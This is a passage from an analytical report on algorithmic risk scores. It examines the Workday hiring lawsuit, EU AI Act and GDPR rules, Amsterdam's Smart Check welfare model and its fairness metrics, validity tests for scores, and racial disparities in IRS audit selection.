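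In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes two tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job advertisement and a CV and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. The plaintiffs allege that the other tool, Workday Assessment Connector, learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer like them, and that its algorithms train only on a company's existing staff. If so, the tool's target is resemblance to existing staff. Workday replied that this tool only connects to other companies' AI features.

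Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at traits like race or age. That claim covers only the system's inputs. If the target is similarity to a young workforce, the system could still score older applicants lower without using their age.

The case has survived several attempts to end or narrow it. In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that issue immediately. Her June ruling let claims under California law proceed. She also allowed an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer to make a feature-proxy argument, that the software screens people out by signs of illness such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

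The plaintiffs have had less success in obtaining evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and it was therefore privileged (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Fagan argues that plaintiffs are best placed to find less discriminatory alternatives, provided they can get data for testing. In this case, they could not get the company's own tests.

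On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday makes two arguments. The first is that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. The second is that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that holds for applicants generally, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday disclosed do not include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software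 disadvantages anyone.

### Scoring conduct under the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned two practices directly relevant to judging people's behaviour. One is social scoring, which means evaluating or classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

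The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 apply this ban to welfare. A benefits agency would break it by estimating the risk of fraud from characteristics with no apparent relevance to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or the claimant's behaviour on social media. The agency may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. In another example of a breach, an agency scores families to find children at risk and removes children over minor matters such as missed medical appointments or traffic fines.

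The benefits example is about a model's inputs, but the rule on disproportionate treatment could also apply to its target. A parent who is investigated for fraud after entering two wrong dates might argue that the investigation is out of proportion to the mistake. Nobody has established that a court would accept this argument, and the parent would first have to show that the model evaluated social behaviour over time. In *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026), Sweden's national human rights body, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, opposed a proposal to expand the use of data analysis to select benefit claims for checks. The institute found it remarkable that the proposal did not discuss social scoring.

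The other ban covers predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The Commission's example is a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also does not cover predictions of administrative offences, which include many breaches of benefit rules. It restricts what a prediction may be based on, but does not specify whether "crime" in the training data means an offence, a conviction or an arrest.

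Systems the bans don't cover may still count as high-risk, which imposes duties on the companies that build them and the institutions that use them.

| Area | High-risk uses include | Left out or uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare | Judging eligibility for essential benefits; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | Models that only choose which claims to check |
| Policing | Estimating a person's risk of offending or reoffending, if not solely by profiling | Forecasts about places; administrative work by tax and customs authorities |
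| Work | Filtering applications and evaluating candidates; monitoring staff and deciding on promotion or dismissal | Narrow supporting tasks that involve no profiling |
| Credit | Assessing whether a person is creditworthy | Detecting financial fraud |
| Education | Detecting forbidden behaviour during tests | AI-text detectors that check coursework |

The uncertain entry for welfare matters most here because the Swedish and Rotterdam models only selected people to check. An agency could argue that such a model does not decide eligibility. The Swedish institute thinks selection models may be high-risk. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and the institute criticises the proposal for not analysing whether this duty would apply to agencies using selection models.

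Some of the duties concern the target. Article 10 requires developers to set out their assumptions about what their data are "supposed to measure and represent". The technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for and describe how the developer labelled the data. A developer who followed these rules conscientiously would have to record that it defined "fraud" as two or more wrong days, and a regulator could ask why it chose that definition.

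None of these duties apply yet. Those for the uses in the table were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force a few days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

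Developers of high-risk AI systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to look for bias. The same amendment extends this permission to institutions that use such systems, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. Its recitals give the example of risk scores for permit applications. The change makes it easier for an agency to find out whether its model flags one ethnic group more than another, but the agency will still lack a record of who meant to cheat.

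### Decisions made by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive has a similar rule for the police.

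An institution can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each score. The Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could deny making a decision, and the lender could not explain the score.

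The SCHUFA test depends on how people use a score in practice. Article 22 would probably not cover a European office that worked like the one in Colorado, where scores rarely changed a decision, but it might cover one that opened a case on every high score. A benefits agency could still argue that an investigation is not a decision with significant effects, but that argument is harder to make if the agency stops payments during the investigation, as Sweden's did.

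In February 2025, the same court ruled on what a person may learn about such a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must see them and weigh the competing interests.

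An explanation of that last kind can be accurate without revealing the fault. A parent might learn that a higher income would have lowered their score, but not that the model predicts mistakes rather than fraud. A good explanation of the "principles" would include what the score estimates, so the parent could object that a mistake is not fraud. The Court did not have to decide whether the law requires explanations to include this.

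In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The authorities had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, so nobody could check them for bias and the judges could not assess whether the model predicted the right thing. The court also found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no penalty follows, but left open whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

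By contrast, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction in Article 22 with permission to make significant decisions automatically, if the person is told and can make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. These rules govern procedure, and a reviewer who sees only the recorded mistakes that the model used may well confirm its result.

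### Is a new rule needed?

Defenders of existing law can argue that it already requires institutions to have evidence for what they claim about people, and that the difficulty is getting institutions to obey. Robodebt's debts, calculated by averaging income, were unlawful under ordinary benefit law, so no special rule about algorithms was needed. The court in *Albemarle* rejected a vague criterion without mentioning software, and a South African court struck down rules that let the state treat bank deposits as income.

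That argument works best when a statute defines the target construct and the institution acts on the proxy directly. Robodebt met both conditions. A fraud score usually meets neither, because it only triggers an investigation, and agencies have wide discretion over whom to investigate. If a parent complains that the model predicts mistakes rather than fraud, the agency can answer that investigators will establish intent later.

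People can use data protection law to challenge the labels in their own records. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and in 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over a list of suspected fraudsters, partly because it contained incorrect information. Someone whose file is labelled "yes fraud" after an honest mistake has good grounds to demand a correction, but correcting one file will not change a model trained on thousands of others.

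The AI Act comes closest to regulating the choice of target, though it mainly requires documentation. For most of the high-risk uses in the table, developers will assess their own compliance, and no outside body will check the system before it goes into use. A duty to write down assumptions would have made Amsterdam's subjective label easier to find and challenge, but someone outside the city government would still have had to ask for evidence that "investigation-worthy" measured what it was supposed to measure.

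## Auditing a score: error rates, validity tests and their limits

Amsterdam disclosed far more about its welfare model, Smart Check, than governments usually do, so outsiders could follow it from design to withdrawal. The city chose a fairness measure, found that the first version of the model failed it and corrected the training data. The bias then changed direction when the model scored real applicants.

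### Smart Check, from design to pilot

In Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether a welfare application looks odd enough to send to investigators. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over that decision. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that, by the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Officials hoped to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

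The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid feature proxies such as postcodes.

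In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to inputs such as year of birth. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the developers removed potentially discriminatory inputs in response but carried on with the project.

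For its fairness measure, the city chose the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The choice has a drawback. If p is a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome, then

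false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p).

When p, the share of a group that deserves investigation, is higher, fewer people in the group can be wrongly flagged. Suppose p is 60 percent in one group and 47 percent in another. If a model wrongly flags the same share of each whole group, people who don't deserve investigation are 1.3 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

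In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

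The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Human selection can be far more lopsided. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Dutch human rights institute, cites an audit that found staff checking student grants had picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin.

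### Reweighting the past

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. A weight of 1.25 makes a past case count as one and a quarter cases during training. A common formula sets each weight to

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label),

which removes any association between group and label in the weighted data. Here is how it works for 1,000 invented cases, half of them from each group:

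| | Labelled investigation-worthy | Weight of those cases | Weight of the other cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western nationality | 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 |

After weighting, the rate is 50 percent in both groups, so the model gains less from inputs that reveal nationality. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

Reweighting works the same way regardless of why the labels differ. If caseworkers had marked too many non-Western applicants as investigation-worthy, the weights would reduce the influence of every such label, including the correct ones, because nobody knows which are wrong. The model also still predicts whether an applicant is "investigation-worthy". None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in Dutch public and semi-public bodies used debiasing methods of this kind. Several preferred to look for the cause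 of a disparity and address it.

On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city had wanted. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

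Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps widened. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, were at an even greater disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that balancing the data by migration background could still leave the model biased against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

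### The live pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time it was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, however, the city's final evaluation concluded that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

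The two accounts of the pilot conflict, and it is hard to say which is right. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, which would have allowed a comparison.

The reversal of the bias may also be less certain than it sounds, and an auditor needs the counts as well as the ratio to judge it. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. If the rate for women were 22 percent higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men, the counts would be 293 women and 240 men, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

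Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Selective labels may have contributed, because the reweighting balanced the groups among people the city had already investigated, which does not guarantee balance among all applicants.

### The argument over stopping

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

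Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, objected that the city was returning to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Amsterdam had promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

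De Zwart had advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that its usefulness justified the risk. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very difficult to defend a pilot in which the algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated too, and said the Participation Council had always maintained this. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

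Berkers and Chen are right that the model should be compared with caseworkers rather than with a perfect process. But the pilot did not establish that the model does better than the caseworkers. The city therefore had good reason to stop, though the pilot's results did not justify ignoring the caseworkers' bias.

### Why the error rates disagree

The first model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants on one measure and against Dutch applicants on another. The published figures are enough to work out why:

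| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives 1 − p, the share of the group that reviewers thought did not deserve investigation. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.403, so p is about 60 percent. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.530, so p is about 47 percent.

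We can also calculate the false negative rate from the table. The model correctly flagged 53.04 − 17.68 = 35.36 percent of non-Dutch applicants. That is 59.2 percent of those who deserved investigation, so it missed 40.8 percent. The same steps give a false negative rate of 55.6 percent for Dutch applicants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these quantities depend on one another:

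FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is one minus the false discovery rate. Amsterdam's figures give

non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259,

which match the published false positive rates. The equation follows from the definitions, so the match confirms only that the figures are consistent with one another. But it does show where the disagreement comes from. The first factor, the odds of deserving investigation, is 1.7 times as large for non-Dutch applicants, and that pushes up their false positive rate even though their flags were more often correct.

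### What the impossibility theorems prove

Chouldechova's result concerns a score that flags people at some threshold. If the positive predictive value is the same in two groups but their base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same. (A score that never flags anybody wrongly, or never flags anybody at all, escapes the conflict.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about probability scores. They set out three conditions:

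- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 percent have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases nearly holds. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

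Lighthouse Reports goes further than either theorem. It writes that when true rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates "will invariably result in greater bias" by the false discovery rate, the flagging rate or both. The theorems prove that certain gaps cannot all be zero. They do not prove that narrowing one gap must widen another, and Amsterdam's own figures supply a counterexample. Imagine that the city had cancelled a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random:

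| | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, a quarter of flags cancelled | Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 53.0% | 39.8% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 32.9% | 25.9% |
| False negative rate | 40.8% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Four of the gaps narrow and the fifth stays the same. No city should do this, because it treats applicants differently by nationality and misses more of the applications that deserve attention. A more accurate model could narrow the gaps without either drawback. If Smart Check had predicted the label perfectly, neither group would have had any false positives or false negatives, and the gap in flagging rates would have fallen from 18.5 to 12.7 points. The false discovery gap grew after Amsterdam's reweighting because of the particular correction used, but this growth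 was not mathematically necessary.

### Base rates that come from the label

The theorems take the base rates as given. In Amsterdam, the base rates of 60 and 47 percent are the shares of applicants whom city staff judged worth investigating, so bias in those judgements would change both the base rates and the error rates.

For example, suppose 47 percent of applicants in both groups deserved investigation, and reviewers had wrongly marked another 12.7 percent of the non-Dutch group. If the model had flagged none of these wrongly marked people, its true false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 33 percent. If it had flagged all of them, the rate would be 57 percent. Because the base rates would be equal, the theorems would no longer rule out a score that was fair by every measure. Reviewers could equally have wrongly marked more of the Dutch group, since caseworkers had wrongly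 flagged Dutch nationals more often. Weerts points out that a dataset alone cannot show whether a difference between groups reflects real inequality or a poor measure.

The rates are also far too high for ordinary applicants, because caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. If 7 percent of Dutch applicants deserved investigation and the model's error rates for them stayed the same, it would flag 27 percent of Dutch applicants, and almost nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. Lighthouse Reports similarly suspects that the threshold was too low for the pilot, because so many of the training cases deserved investigation.

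### Random checks

Auditors generally need random checks to estimate error rates reliably, but the professionals Weerts interviewed gave several reasons why organisations resist them. Inspectors find it pointless to examine people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. Some checks would be unethical, such as lending money to people who are very unlikely to be able to repay it, just to see whether they do. And if violations are rare, an organisation may not have the staff to check enough people.

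Small samples are a less serious problem for estimating false positive rates than false negative rates. If 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks will find about 30 frauds, of which perhaps three will come from a group that makes up a tenth of applicants. Three cases are too few to estimate the group's false negative rate. But the same checks would include about 97 members of the group who had committed no fraud, enough for a rough estimate of how often the model wrongly flags them.

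Auditors can also use random checks as a baseline for judging a model. Sweden's benefits agency had a random sample, but its fairness test did not account for how often each group in that sample made mistakes.

Even random checks provide no evidence of intent if investigators record only mistakes.

### Testing the target itself

The most direct test of a target compares scores with a better measure of the construct, one group at a time. If people in two groups have the same score but differ on the better measure, the score means different things for the two groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found this when they compared predicted cost with illness. For a fraud score, an auditor could take a random sample of people with similar scores from each group and have investigators establish intent. This would be slow and expensive, and the investigators could have biases of their own.

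Where no better measure exists, an auditor can still check whether a score predicts something that it shouldn't. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a statistical test of this kind. The auditor names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the target construct, and an impermissible one, such as race. In an unequal society, even a valid score may correlate with race. The test therefore requires only that the score predict the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. It has three steps:

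1. Using data set aside for the purpose, convert the score into a probability for each outcome separately. Coston does this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores.
2. For each person and each outcome, calculate a loss, such as −ln(q), where q is the probability given to what actually happened. Better predictions have lower losses.
3. Compare each person's loss on the impermissible outcome with their loss on the permissible ones.

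With one permissible outcome, the null hypothesis is

E[loss on impermissible outcome] ≤ E[loss on permissible outcome],

which means that the score predicts race, say, at least as well as it predicts the intended outcome. If the data reject this hypothesis, the score passes. With several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks each person's losses and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worse than chance would put it.

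Coston tried the test on American law school data. One model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. Two more models used adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second model can recover a trait, here race or gender, from its internal representation. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. A separate analysis of COMPAS used rearrest within two years as the permissible outcome.

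| Score | Impermissible outcome | p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary admissions model | Gender | About 0 | Passes |
| Ordinary admissions model | Race | About 1 | Not established |
| Model trained to hide gender | Gender | About 0 | Passes |
| Model trained to hide race | Race | About 1 | Not established |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.0255 | Not established |
| COMPAS | Being under 25 | About 1 | Not established |

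COMPAS narrowly failed to pass the test for race. Coston tested two hypotheses on the same data, so the smaller p-value had to be 0.025 or lower. COMPAS would have passed a single test at the usual level of 0.05.

For the ordinary admissions model, race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91 percent of people. Much of this could be due to the base rate, because 93 percent of the people in the data are white. After calibration, a score with no information would give everybody a 93 percent chance of being white, for an average loss of 0.25. The same score would have an average loss of 0.69 on an outcome that splits people in half, such as above-median grades, so race would appear to be better predicted even though the score had no information about either outcome.

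Coston applies calibration to stop base rates from distorting the comparison, but calibration cannot remove this difference. Without calibration, both admissions models would have appeared to pass the test for race.

The ordinary model's AUCs are separate evidence against it, at 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the first-year grades it was supposed to predict. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is much weaker. Its scores correlate with race at 0.10, less than with any of the permissible outcomes, so it may have failed mostly because of the base rate. The result for age in COMPAS is open to the same doubt, since under-25s were only a third of even the highest-scoring tenth of defendants. An auditor could reduce the problem by measuring how much each score improves on a constant guess.

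Coston stresses that a failed test is inconclusive. The procedure limits the chance that an invalid score will pass, but a valid score can still fail if there are too few cases. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the score still fails, reconsidering the target and the task. Adjusting the model repeatedly until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

A score could pass the validity test by predicting rearrest better than race, even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime. If a welfare agency named "the form contained a mistake" as its permissible outcome, its score could pass without any evidence about fraud. The COMPAS data also have selective labels, because they exclude detained defendants.

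### Who gets the data

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its records on individual applicants. Officials instead ran the journalists' code on the real data and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. The totals covered three datasets and the model before and after reweighting, broken down by traits such as gender, age, nationality and parenthood.

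The method depends on trusting the institution under audit. The newsroom saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some results differed slightly from those in its bias report. The totals also covered one trait at a time, so the newsroom could not use them to test de Zwart's warning about migrant women.

Institutions often lack the data to audit themselves. Weerts explains that Dutch law has no general exception allowing organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test for discrimination, and the exception in the AI Act covers only AI systems. Some organisations compare postcodes as a rough substitute. Auditors examined the student grant checks using individual records on migration background from Statistics Netherlands, but it has no such records on religion or sexual orientation.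 The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis has developed a tool that lets a public body test an algorithm through a third party without seeing the sensitive data.

Some organisations are reluctant to run such tests. Several of Weerts's interviewees said that their organisations gave the tests low priority or feared for their reputation, and that organisations sometimes decided not to test at all. American litigants face a different obstacle. In the lawsuit against Workday, a judge ruled that the company's bias tests were privileged.

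### Accepting the institution's aim

Even with full access, an auditor usually starts from an aim that somebody else has chosen. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that such an audit can certify an unequal policy. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and the choice then reaches the public with the authority of an audit. They do not accuse auditors of deliberately hiding discrimination.

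They propose that every audit of a consequential system also cover four matters:

- who defined the problem, and what alternatives they considered
- who controls the data and the model
- who gains from the system, and who bears its errors, delays and paperwork
- who can challenge a decision and get it corrected

These questions could have exposed the weakness of Amsterdam's label early, because the city would have had to explain why "investigation-worthy" represented its aim. They are less useful for settling a disagreement about the aim itself. Amsterdam built the model in-house, disclosed its inputs and consulted benefit recipients, who told it to stop, but their advice was not binding. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected people to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it, but a city would still have to decide whether that influence includes a veto.

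The data professionals in Weerts's study often had little say in the choice of target either. Some said that the organisation had already settled it or that no better variable was available. Others said that managers had not defined the purpose clearly enough for them to choose a target. De Zwart proposed a different purpose, asking why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it.

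## Choosing and measuring a better target

Anyone repairing a risk score should first write down what the institution wants to know, then compare several recorded outcomes with it before choosing one. The hospital study did this for cost and illness. The best example for people's conduct is American tax auditing. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns at random, so it has audit results for taxpayers it did not select on suspicion.

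### What a tax audit should look for

The IRS audited about 0.5 percent of the roughly 148 million individual tax returns for 2014. It audited people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) at more than four times the rate of people who did not. The EITC is a payment to low and middle earners that depends on their income and number of children.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined whether Black taxpayers face more audits than others. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood, using Bayes' rule:

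P(Black | names, place) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black).

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method counts each taxpayer as partly Black and partly non-Black, in proportion to the probability that the taxpayer is Black. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1.

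An invented example shows how the two methods err. Two neighbourhoods are the same size, and 80 percent of taxpayers are Black in one and 20 percent in the other. The IRS audits 3.3 percent of Black taxpayers and 1.3 percent of others in the first, and 3.0 and 1.0 percent in the second, so the true overall gap is 2.18 points. A researcher who knows only where people live sees audit rates of 2.9 and 1.4 percent. The weighted averages give a gap of 0.90 points, which is too small because each group's average includes many members of the other. The straight line gives

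(2.9 − 1.4) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.5 points,

which is too large because it attributes the neighbourhood's own effect to race. The truth lies between the two estimates as long as both errors run in these directions. To check that they do, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina's voter register, which lists race.

By these two estimates, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. Much of the gap arose among EITC claimants. By the weighted method, the IRS audited 3.0 percent of Black claimants and 1.0 percent of other claimants. The gap remained among people who had underpaid by similar amounts.

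The choice of target explains a large part of this. An automated programme, the Dependent Database, picked about three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. It looks for people who claim credits they do not qualify for, but a claimant can also underpay by hiding income. Elzayn and colleagues took the EITC returns from nearly 72,000 random audits and ranked them by different targets. For each target, they made one ranking from a model's predictions and another from what the random audits had found. They then simulated auditing the top 1.45 percent of each ranking.

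| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment found | Audits with hidden business income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| Overclaimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |
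| All unpaid tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |

Selecting audits by predicted total unpaid tax finds about 70 percent more money per audit than selecting them by predicted overclaimed credits. It also reverses the racial gap in audit rates, so neither target produces equal rates.

The reversal happens because the two targets identify different mistakes. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the credit, which was at most $6,143 for the EITC in 2014, but hidden income has no such limit. The biggest underpayments therefore come from people with substantial business income who hide enough of it to appear to qualify for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often claim a child who does not meet the rules (27 percent, compared with 16 percent of others). One likely reason is that a person who lives with an unmarried partner generally can't claim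 the partner's child, even if they help to support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

Another choice is whether to predict the size of an error or only its presence. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS's selection algorithm has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported. GAO, the federal government's auditor, found that the IRS judged the Dependent Database mainly by its "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. On that measure, a $50 mistake counts as much as a $5,000 one. An unanswered letter may also count as a success, because the IRS generally disallows the credit when the taxpayer doesn't reply. As in Robodebt, a missing reply is poor evidence of an error, and Elzayn and colleagues note that non-response is more common among Black taxpayers.

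In the 2023 version of their study, Elzayn and colleagues listed minimising the no-change rate among the policies that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. In the 2024 version, however, Black claimants' audit rate relative to others' depended more on what counted as an error than on whether the model predicted the error's size. Predicting whether an audit would find at least $100, instead of how much it would find, raised that relative rate when the target was all unpaid tax, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits.

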